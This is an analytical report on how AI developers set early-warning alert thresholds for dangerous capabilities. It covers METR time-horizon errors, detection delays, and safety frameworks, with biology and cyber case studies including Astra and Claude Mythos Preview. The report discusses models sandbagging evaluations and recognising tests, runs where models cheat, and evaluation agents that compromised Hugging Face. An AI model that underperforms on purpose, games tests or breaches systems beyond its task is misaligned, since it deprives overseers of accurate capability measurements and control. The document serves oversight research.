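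In one check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this was strictly better than the model's real performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter. Without them, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Other errors make scores too low, which delays an alarm. Removing seven faulty tasks raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR also counts a run as a failure if the model cheats, and counting those runs as successes would have given 3 hours 50 minutes. The first change adds 0.36 doublings and the second 0.51, so the example's margin of 0.82 doublings covers either one but not quite both.

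Removing the faulty tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%, so this kind of error largely cancels out when comparing two scores from the same suite. It doesn't cancel in the example, because the 64-hour figure is based on what an attacker would need rather than on a score from the suite.

### Models that notice tests or hold back

The *z* and *σ* in the formula describe errors that are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Deliberate underperformance by the model only lowers the score, and repeating the test doesn't average out that error.

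A model can underperform only on tests if it can recognise them, and models are fairly good at that. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 conversations, some from tests and some from real use. The models' scores for telling them apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is again equivalent to guessing, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers did better than that developer's older ones. The researchers asked the models directly, so the results show that models can tell the difference when asked, but not how often they consider it unprompted or what they then do. A model that notices a test might also score too high, for example by exploiting the way the test awards points.

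*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether evaluators can recover hidden ability. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them. Better prompting didn't reliably restore the missing performance, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task did so consistently. This training sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't underperforming, so a jump after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding ability. That ambiguity matters a great deal when judging whether a model is deceptive, but hardly at all when setting an alert, because the developer wants the higher score in either case.

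Deliberate underperformance would also distort the growth term. Suppose true horizons double three times a year, and each year's models hide one more doubling than the previous year's. The measured horizon would then double only twice a year, and a developer would estimate *d* as 6 months instead of 4. This would raise the alert threshold from 4.5 hours to 7.2, when it should be lowered.

No fixed margin can account for a model that underperforms on purpose, because a capable enough model could choose almost any score below its real ability. Developers need separate evidence that the model tried its best, and without it they should widen the margin or disregard a low score. To look for such evidence with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR read the model's reasoning, compared its time horizon with its results on other benchmarks, and asked OpenAI to confirm that nobody had suppressed relevant abilities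 and that the results matched the growth in training computation. METR thought serious deception was unlikely, but it called its evidence weak and had not verified what OpenAI told it.

### How detection falls behind

An alarm can come late if tests are too sparse, even when the models are honest and the tests are well run. Bova and colleagues quantify this delay with a model of detection in which danger lies on a single scale and tests never overstate it. The evaluator's estimate is therefore never above the true level, and with a constant sensitivity of *k* it settles at about 1/*k* below that level on average. The average gap is about half a unit at a sensitivity of 2 and two units at a sensitivity of 0.5.

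In the paper's illustrations, danger runs from 0 to 10, rises by one unit per time step, and becomes unacceptable at 5. Two sets of tests are compared, one four times as sensitive as the other. The more sensitive set takes an average of 0.5 steps to detect that danger has reached 5. The less sensitive set takes an average of 1.5 steps and misses the crossing altogether almost 10% of the time.

Results get much worse if evaluators haven't built enough hard tests. When sensitivity is only 0.1 at level 6 and above, the better set misses the crossing about 10% of the time and the weaker one about 40%. If the threshold lies in the thinly tested region, both miss it more than 80% of the time. Results also suffer if evaluators put all their resources into tests beyond the threshold. With little testing below level 6, the average delay grows by about one step, and the estimate is far too low when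 models reach the threshold.

The alert formula omits this delay because it assumes that a test reveals the current score immediately. Suppose one unit of danger equals one doubling, so that a time step is four months. The better tests then add two months to the testing interval, and the weaker ones add six, which is longer than the developer needs for its safeguards.

Bova and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget should cover both harder tests and tests near the current frontier. A developer that tests only near the frontier relies on past estimates to locate it. If those estimates were too low, the new tests will be too easy, and the error grows. A developer that tests only around the threshold sees no trend and may cut its spending because nothing seems to be happening.

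Their advice on how often to test is less direct. In their model, test results carry over when the AI improves, so repeating old tests adds nothing, and only tests between the old and new levels of danger provide information. But they warn that testing rarely while developers take large steps can lead to sudden surprises. In the four-month example, monthly testing would raise the alert threshold from 4.5 hours to 6.4. That is worth having, provided the tests are hard enough to detect what the newer models can do. Starting late is the worst option, because the developer then has to build the hard tests in a hurry with little idea of how fast danger is rising.

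These results are best read as a guide to which mistakes are worst, because Bova and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate the sensitivity of any real test. They also say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice.

### False alarms and missed warnings

A buffer that covers several things going wrong at once will usually be larger than necessary. If the score in the example is accurate and nobody can elicit a higher one, a model at 4.5 hours is 15 months away from 64 hours. Even if the alarm comes three months late, the safeguards will be ready seven months before anyone needs them.

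An early alarm of this kind costs money and may delay products. A false alarm, where the danger never arrives or the score was measuring the wrong skill, also damages credibility. One barrier to effective testing that Bova and colleagues list is that people facing a deadline may dismiss a first warning as a false positive, then build new tests to justify the dismissal. Even if the first test detected the danger promptly, everyone still treats the model as safer than it is.

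How cautious to be depends on the two costs. If acting needlessly costs *F* and missing a real warning costs *M*, a developer should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds

$$\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a missed warning is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, that probability is about 2%. The same choice determines *z* in the alert formula. The alert threshold is 6.0 hours to guard against 80% of measurement errors, 4.5 hours for 95% and 3.6 hours for 99%. Going from 95% to 99% triggers the alert only about six weeks earlier, which seems acceptable if the harm would be catastrophic.

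The burden of a false alarm also depends on how the developer responds. METR's protocol recommends very conservative thresholds partly because the first response can be modest. The developer can pause and build better, more targeted tests before it commits to expensive protection against a risk that might not exist. This suggests using two alerts, a low one that triggers further testing and a higher one that triggers work on safeguards.

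METR acknowledges that a developer allowed to answer an alarm by writing new tests would face intense pressure and have plenty of opportunity to design them so that its model passes. It wants independent experts to examine the new tests. A developer could also write down, before an alarm goes off, which results would show that the alarm was false.

### When a new method changes the growth rate

Growth is the largest part of the buffer in both versions of the example, and the hardest to bound. METR made a careful attempt with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, projecting forwards from the measured horizon instead of subtracting from a danger level. It resampled its data to get many plausible combinations of current horizon and growth rate, extended each one, and took the 97.5th percentile. It also moved the starting point back by 60 days, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal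 use before the release. This gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026.

METR thought most reasonable projections would stay under 20 hours, a level it still considered too low for catastrophic risk from automated AI research or from models that spread by themselves. Relying on reasonable projections is better than adding up separate worst cases, because it accounts for how unlikely those cases are to coincide. But METR warned that it couldn't rule out a break in the trend, for instance after a breakthrough in algorithms.

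In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. This does not strictly contradict METR's projection, which was for OpenAI's models, while Mythos Preview is Anthropic's. The true horizon might also have been below 13 hours. Still, if a company bases its buffer on its own past pace, a rival's model can reach the dangerous capability first. That matters if the safeguards include work by outsiders, such as repairing vulnerable software.

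Reasoning models had already caused a larger break in the trend. If the developer in the example had used METR's original doubling time of seven months, it would have set its alert at 8.2 hours. Because horizons were actually doubling every four months, its safeguards could have been ready more than three months too late.

Reasoning models not only improved faster but also started from a higher level. That jump uses up part of the buffer immediately, and the steeper trend uses up the rest faster. Epoch AI points out that several things changed within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer, so it is hard to say which one a forecaster should have watched.

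Making the buffer large enough for the next such change could put the alert threshold too low to be useful. If the next method added one doubling at once and tripled the growth rate, the threshold in the example would have to be set at about 8 minutes. Models passed that level years ago, so the alert would not help a developer decide when to start work.

It makes more sense to watch for a break in the trend itself. In the four-month example, horizons should rise by 0.75 doublings between tests. If the errors in two successive scores are independent, a rise of more than 1.9 doublings would happen by chance only 5% of the time. If the growth rate tripled, the rise at the first test would exceed that limit about two times in three, but if it only doubled, the rise would do so less than a third of the time. Detection should be somewhat better in practice, because successive scores on one suite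 share many of their errors. A developer that waits to detect a faster pace from the scores may still lose one or two testing intervals that it can't spare at that pace.

The developer has earlier information, because it knows when it has changed its training method or greatly increased its computing power. METR therefore hopes to use developers' plans to catch a break in the trend early. Either change should trigger a new test immediately, regardless of the schedule, and the developer should stop relying on the old doubling time until it has enough results to estimate a new one.

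## What safety frameworks require and what warning they gave

The leading AI developers promise to watch for dangerous abilities, but none of their main safety frameworks contains an alert threshold calculated this way. A safety framework is a company's public policy on how it tests for such abilities and responds to them. The latest versions of the three best-known frameworks are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025), which OpenAI still used in September 2026 to classify its Astra model.

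| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a test | The first outside release of a new frontier model, or a later version that is materially more capable | A Risk Report falling due, or a model significantly more capable than those already analysed | A new frontier model or an unexpectedly large gain in ability |
| How often | No fixed interval | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | No fixed interval, but automated tests run more often than expert ones |
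| Alert threshold or buffer | Alert thresholds, without numbers | None | "Indicative thresholds" for automated tests, without numbers |
| What an alert requires | An assessment of how close the danger is, then a response plan | No separate alert | Closer tests by experts, then safeguards if the model has reached a capability threshold |

OpenAI's arrangement resembles the pair of alerts described earlier, a low one that triggers more testing and a higher one that triggers safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines OpenAI's High level as ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and its Critical level as ability that could open new ones. The 2025 text listed no safeguards for Critical cyber ability and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified some. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out this gap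 and adds that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the tests.

Anthropic sets capability thresholds but no earlier thresholds below them. For each one, it lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do but won't promise to do alone. It commits to delaying a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors all have strong safety measures that it needs to match. It acknowledges that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" might be sensible for automated AI research.

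### Google DeepMind's early-warning evaluations

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, its staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm and work out the minimum ability it would need for each. Early-warning evaluations test how close a model is to that level. The alert threshold is meant to flag when a model might reach the level before the next full assessment.

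In the formula for the alert threshold, this covers growth between tests but not growth while the developer prepares safeguards. In the example with a danger level of 64 hours and a doubling every four months, leaving out the five months of safeguard work raises the alert threshold from 4.5 hours to 10.8. The developer can make up the time for misuse safeguards by delaying a release, but that doesn't help if someone steals the model in the meantime, so security work needs the longer warning.

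The alert also needn't be a test score, because Google DeepMind may base it on expert assessments and other information. When a model sets it off, staff and outside experts assess how close the danger is and write a response plan, which will usually include safeguards. If they conclude the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

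A company that can move its alert threshold after a model has crossed it faces the same pressure that METR described for companies allowed to write new tests, even though it makes sense to raise a threshold that is known to be too low. The framework doesn't require the company to publish the old and new values. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, also finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

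The mechanism has produced at least one public warning. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the Critical Capability Level. The company thought a revised model might reach that level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels for harms that are significant but less than severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight. A model reaching the lower weapons level would also give some warning of the higher one, but the levels differ in how much harm could result, and that difference may not correspond to an even step in ability.

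### How the numbers disappeared

All three companies once had numerical rules for retesting, based on effective compute. OpenAI's first framework (December 2023) called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled. Google DeepMind's (May 2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests at every fourfold increase and every three months, with a sixfold safety buffer.

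Under Anthropic's framework, a model could score just below the alert in one test and have four times the effective compute by the next. Because the buffer was sixfold, effective compute could then grow by only another factor of 1.5 before the model became dangerous. Anthropic illustrates the pace of progress with a ninefold increase in effective compute per year. At that rate, the company would have had about two months to prepare safeguards in the worst case.

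In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer. It had found that the shorter interval made teams prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques couldn't predict buffers confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

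The missed deadline was trivial, but the missing buffer was much more serious because the policy had stated a safety margin that nobody had measured. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the buffer with a qualitative standard, which allowed the company to deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds.

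The 2026 policy has no compute rule either. Such a rule requires more frequent tests when progress speeds up. At Anthropic's illustrative pace, a fourfold increase in effective compute takes 7.6 months, but at twice that pace it takes 3.8. With reports every six months, effective compute would grow threefold between reports at the first pace and ninefold at the second.

Anthropic partly makes up for this with reports outside the schedule. It must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Tying reports to changes in the models is an improvement over a fixed schedule, but Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly".

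One of Anthropic's current thresholds does include a number, the doubling in the pace of AI progress that METR investigated. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026 and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it equally. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI to do its research while this measure stayed flat. If the other factors then stopped slowing progress, the acceleration would appear all at once.

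### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. An ideal policy sets in advance how effective a model's safeguards must be if the model reaches a preset level of risk on a measurable indicator. If the safeguards can't be made that effective, the company pauses.

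The study's "risk treatment" dimension covers both safeguards and monitoring against preset thresholds. The monitoring criteria include how often a company tests, whether its elicitation matches what attackers could manage, how it accounts for later improvements to a model, and whether outsiders check the tests. The median score for risk treatment was 21%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 54%.

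Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, usually because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Many companies also wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little would score badly. The study also checks whether commitments are present, not how good they are. The scores are still useful evidence about warning, because outsiders can't know that a warning should have been given if nobody wrote down what would trigger it. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, but the company replaced it two months later, so that score doesn't describe the current policy.

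### Biology in 2025

The first big test of these frameworks concerned whether AI models could help with biological weapons. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, as it had done for every earlier model, though it hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed it.

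Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models describes a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The average score was 25% for those with only the internet, 42% for those with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for those with Opus 4. The Opus 4 score was about 2.5 times the internet-only score. Anthropic had judged beforehand that the risk would be acceptable at a ratio of up to 2.8 and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk.

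So Opus 4 was below both of Anthropic's numbers, and Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. That was sensible, because the trial could not have settled whether the true factor was below them too. The averages for Opus 4 and the control group each had a margin of 13 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the true factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. A strict rule based on the central estimate would not have required the safeguards, even though the data didn't rule out the danger.

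The public warning came about three months before the safeguards were needed, but Anthropic had already published plans for ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024. The plans included filters that check requests and answers, access controls, and a process for responding to newly discovered ways around the protections. Anthropic had at least seven months to work on the safeguards, and it gained most of that time by planning for the next level before any alert. A developer can plan this way even with poor forecasts.

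OpenAI gave a similar warning. In its February 2025 report on deep research, a tool that gathers and analyses information online, it wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In June, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it outlined plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and tighter security. In July, about five months after the first warning, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

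In both cases, scores on tests of knowledge and planning rose before anyone had shown that a model could help with the physical work. The warnings may have been too early, since CSIS cites a laboratory trial in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference. But that result came after the warnings, and the models kept improving. Even if the 2025 warnings were false, they led the companies to build working safeguards, though these cost some money and blocked some legitimate biology questions.

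### Cyberattacks and Claude Mythos Preview

For cyberattacks, the warning was shorter and the jump larger. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was assuming its new models could be High in cyber ability, and was training them to respond safely and strengthening them for defensive work. OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in February 2026, about two months later.

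The same month, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6, which completed half the steps in AISI's simulated network attack on average, and AISI had sharply cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks. Both measures changed before any model finished the attack, which Claude Mythos Preview was the first to do in April. Anthropic didn't release that model generally, but gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their software.

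Anthropic's capability thresholds did not require this decision, because none of them covered cyber capabilities. The company noticed the danger through its tests and used its judgment. This counts in favour of judgment, but it also means that outsiders had no rule they could use to predict the decision, and could not tell how much weaker a model would have had to be for Anthropic to release it as usual.

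In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had come about seven months ahead of trend, while the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Turning a known flaw into a working attack is a separate skill from finding the flaw, so a warning system that averaged the two into a single cyber score would have understated the jump in exploitation.

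Seven months is also a large part of any realistic buffer. The developer in the earlier example allowed for eight months of growth, so a model seven months ahead of trend would have left it with one month, plus whatever remained of its margins for elicitation and error.

The step count gave at most two months' notice, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave software makers more time by withholding the model, but only until other developers caught up. In July the openly downloadable Kimi K3, though weaker overall, also finished the attack once. On this one measure, defenders had about three months between the first model that could complete the attack and the first one whose developer couldn't restrict access to it.

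### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's next warning was shorter still. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, it could no longer rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given a general goal.

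On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of known flaws on which Kimi K3 had scored 32%. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws that it found during the test. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

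This result clearly demonstrates the ability, so it came too late to be an early warning. A perfect score also doesn't show how far the model's ability exceeds what the test can measure. The warning was OpenAI's 7 August statement, which was about a model that already existed and may already have crossed the threshold.

OpenAI created most of its lead time by slowing down. In July, agents running a cyber evaluation compromised the AI company Hugging Face, after which OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. In August, it stopped work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as slowing development until the safeguards were ready. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted one on 28 August.

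OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments, restrict network access and monitor the model's reasoning and actions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring has an overhead of about 20% of computing power. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of disallowed requests and Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026) and at first limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

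The 2025 framework required a halt once a model was Critical and OpenAI had no suitable safeguards. In August OpenAI hadn't yet decided that Astra was Critical, and by the time it had, it considered the safeguards sufficient. The requirement didn't cover the weeks in between, when the company couldn't exclude the danger, which is the period an alert threshold is meant to cover.

Measured from the first public warning, the lead times were:

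| Case | First public warning | Company treats the model as having reached the level | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology (High) | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 months |
| Anthropic, biology (ASL-3) | February 2025 | May 2025 | 3 months |
| OpenAI, cyber (High) | December 2025 | February 2026 | 2 months |
| OpenAI, cyber (Critical) | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 25 days |

Company staff presumably knew somewhat earlier in each case. Four cases from two companies are too few to establish a trend, and the thresholds differ. Still, none of these lead times is longer than the five months that the developer in the earlier example needed for its safeguards, and the last is much shorter.

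### Judgment or fixed numbers

Anthropic argues for using judgment because preset tests can miss new risks or set off alarms too soon, and because its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one in advance. It also thinks the science is too immature to say how large a buffer should be. Google DeepMind also expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis. The biology decision supports the use of judgment, since it led Anthropic to be more cautious than its numbers alone would have.

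In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research institute GovAI adds that companies should be honest about their constraints instead of keeping commitments they won't follow. That seems right about the old sixfold buffer, which gave readers more confidence than the tests justified. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

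Critics think that flexibility defeats the purpose of a framework. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to create a "forcing function" that would make a company hurry to build certain protections if it couldn't safely train a stronger model without them. A vaguer trigger makes that work easier to put off. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

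Thresholds without numbers have still led to public warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI both warned about biology, and OpenAI warned twice about cyberattacks. But all of these warnings depended on staff deciding that their doubts were serious enough, and outsiders can't count the times staff should have spoken up and didn't. In February 2026, Anthropic found that ruling out its threshold for AI research required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It responded by writing a report on sabotage risks for Opus 4.6, even though it judged the model to be below the threshold.

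A fixed score that requires a company to build expensive security could easily be wrong. Anthropic's objections are also much weaker if the score only requires the company to test again and publish the result, because a mistake would then matter little. Publishing the result would also give outsiders a record to check. Anthropic could still be more cautious than the score required, as it was with Opus 4.

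### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, but lets them choose the thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of these laws specifies what score should trigger an alert or how large a buffer to keep.

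Some companies now keep a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers California and EU law. The company still uses its Preparedness Framework for its own decisions and may define catastrophic risk differently there.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The threat of a fine could discourage companies from making the precise commitments that a warning system needs, because it would be much harder to fine a company for breaking a promise to test "as appropriate" than for breaking a promise to retest at every fourfold increase in effective compute. Audits like those in Illinois could help if auditors ask for the internal alert thresholds and check whether the company changed them after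 a model crossed one.
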